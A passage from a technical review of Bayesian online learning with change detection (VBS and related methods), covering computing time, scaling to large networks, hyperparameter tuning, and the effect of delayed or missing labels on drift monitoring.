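A larger beam reduced the tracking error slightly, from 0.128 metres with 5 histories to 0.120 with 15 and 0.118 with 30. The paper gives the setting as 175 grams at 1.5 metres per second, but the figure for 15 histories matches its main result for 2.5 metres per second, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

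### Computing time

With a small last layer, tracking more histories in the beam adds little computing time. On the drone, prediction and updating took 7.4 milliseconds per step with 5 histories and 7.7 with 30, because a graphics processor handles all the histories at once. The controller sends commands 30 times a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds for each, including the time to plan. But the calculations ran on a desktop computer that communicated with the drone by WiFi. *ARCADE* includes no test on the drone's own, much weaker computer.

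Linear models with many features are slower. In the malware experiment of Li and colleagues, VBS with K = 6 took 12 hours, or about 0.4 seconds per program, while VCL took less than 0.006 seconds per program. VBS would still have kept up with the stream, even with its avoidable matrix inversions, because the dataset averages only about 80 programs a day.

Full neural networks need much more computation. In the image experiments, Li and colleagues trained for 150 passes over each batch, and a beam of six needs 12 such training runs, or 1,800 passes in total. This took about six minutes per batch on six graphics processors, which is acceptable if a batch arrives every hour, but not if the model has to respond within seconds.

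### Scaling to large networks

A full covariance matrix for a network with 100,000 weights has 10 billion entries, and each history in the beam needs a separate matrix. VBS avoids storing these matrices by treating the weights as independent, which makes its evidence bounds less accurate. Updating only the last layer also avoids the problem and keeps the evidence exact for regression, but it leaves the features fixed.

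Duran-Martin's thesis develops compromises between these two. One writes the weights as b + Au, where u is a short vector and a warm-up phase determines the offset b and the matrix A. The method then updates only u online. If u has 100 entries, its covariance matrix has 10,000. Another method, PULSE, combines such a subspace for the earlier layers with a separate treatment of the last layer, so the features can still adapt to some extent.

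A third method, the low-rank extended Kalman filter, updates every weight. It approximates the network by a linear function near the current estimate and stores the precision matrix as a diagonal matrix plus WWᵀ, where W has only a few columns. With ten columns, 100,000 weights require 1.1 million numbers per history. Tempering is easy because it just multiplies the diagonal by β and W by √β. For regression, the linear approximation also gives a normal predictive density, which a change test could use directly instead of comparing two training runs.

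Even if the model detects a shift, these approximations prevent it from representing the right response well when that response lies outside the subspace or depends on correlations that the few columns don't capture.

### Data for tuning

A user has to choose at least β and ξ₀ before deployment. Li and colleagues list the search for good values as a limitation of their method. For the gas sensors, they tried 12 prior change probabilities and 5 values of β, or 60 combinations, each of which required a run over labelled data. For basketball, they also tried 7 noise variances.

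The tuning data have to contain shifts like those that will occur in deployment. A month of data without a shift can't show which β works best after a shift. On Elec2, a forgetting rate tuned on the first few months worked poorly in the following years.

*ARCADE* has five settings and suggests ranges for four of them that should work in practice, including 0.01 to 0.10 for π and 0.90 to 0.999 for β. Because the method squares β, even a value of 0.90 discards only 19% of the past at each detection. A user who expects large shifts after long stable periods would need a much lower β.

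### Late and missing labels

Robots are a convenient application because the next state arrives a fraction of a second after each prediction, so the prediction can be checked almost immediately. In many other deployments, the outcome takes months or never becomes known. Without the outcome, VBS's accuracy can't be measured. VBS also can't test for changes, update its parameters or reweight its histories, because all three steps depend on p(y|x, θ), the probability of the observed target.

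If labels are only late, the method still works, but the delay adds to its response time. Suppose batches of 25 arrive in the running example and their labels come four batches later. After a shift, the model makes 100 more predictions with the old estimate before it can test the first new batch. Labels that arrive out of order are also a problem because a change history requires batches to be in sequence. The user has to wait for the slowest labels or rerun the updates from a saved state.

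*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measured the effect of label delay on drift detection for a mental health classifier. When labels were immediate, an alarm that responded to a 5% drop in precision went off soon after the decline began. With realistic delays of months to years, it never went off during the simulation.

Tests on the inputs alone did no better in that study. One compared the distributions of 22 features at every step. It raised occasional alarms even before the drift, and its alarms were unrelated to the drift's size. Another never raised an alarm. Other work is consistent with these results. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and practice, notes that input tests need no labels but can flag harmless shifts. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes such measures as only weakly correlated with actual performance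 losses.

Better label-free monitors exist, but they need assumptions. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tracks disagreement between models and proves that this can detect harmful shifts of a certain kind. Such a monitor could replace the change variable but not the update, because unlabelled inputs don't show what the new parameters of a model of p(y|x) should be. Tempering the posterior after an alarm would make the model less confident but leave its estimate unchanged.

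Using the model's own predictions as labels would make a shift harder to detect. In the running example, 25 such labels, all 0, double the precision and lower the probability of a change from the prior 0.10 to 0.07, regardless of whether the true mean has changed.

A small number of real labels is more useful. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few real labels with many synthetic ones and uses the real ones to correct for errors in the synthetic ones. It can therefore control false alarms without assuming, as fully label-free methods do, that the deployed model's confidence is accurate. VBS can also learn from a labelled sample, as long as the choice of which cases to label doesn't depend on their outcomes, but it becomes less sensitive. When the mean moves to 1, the change probability is 0.75 if all 25 labels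 in a batch arrive and 0.15 if only five do.
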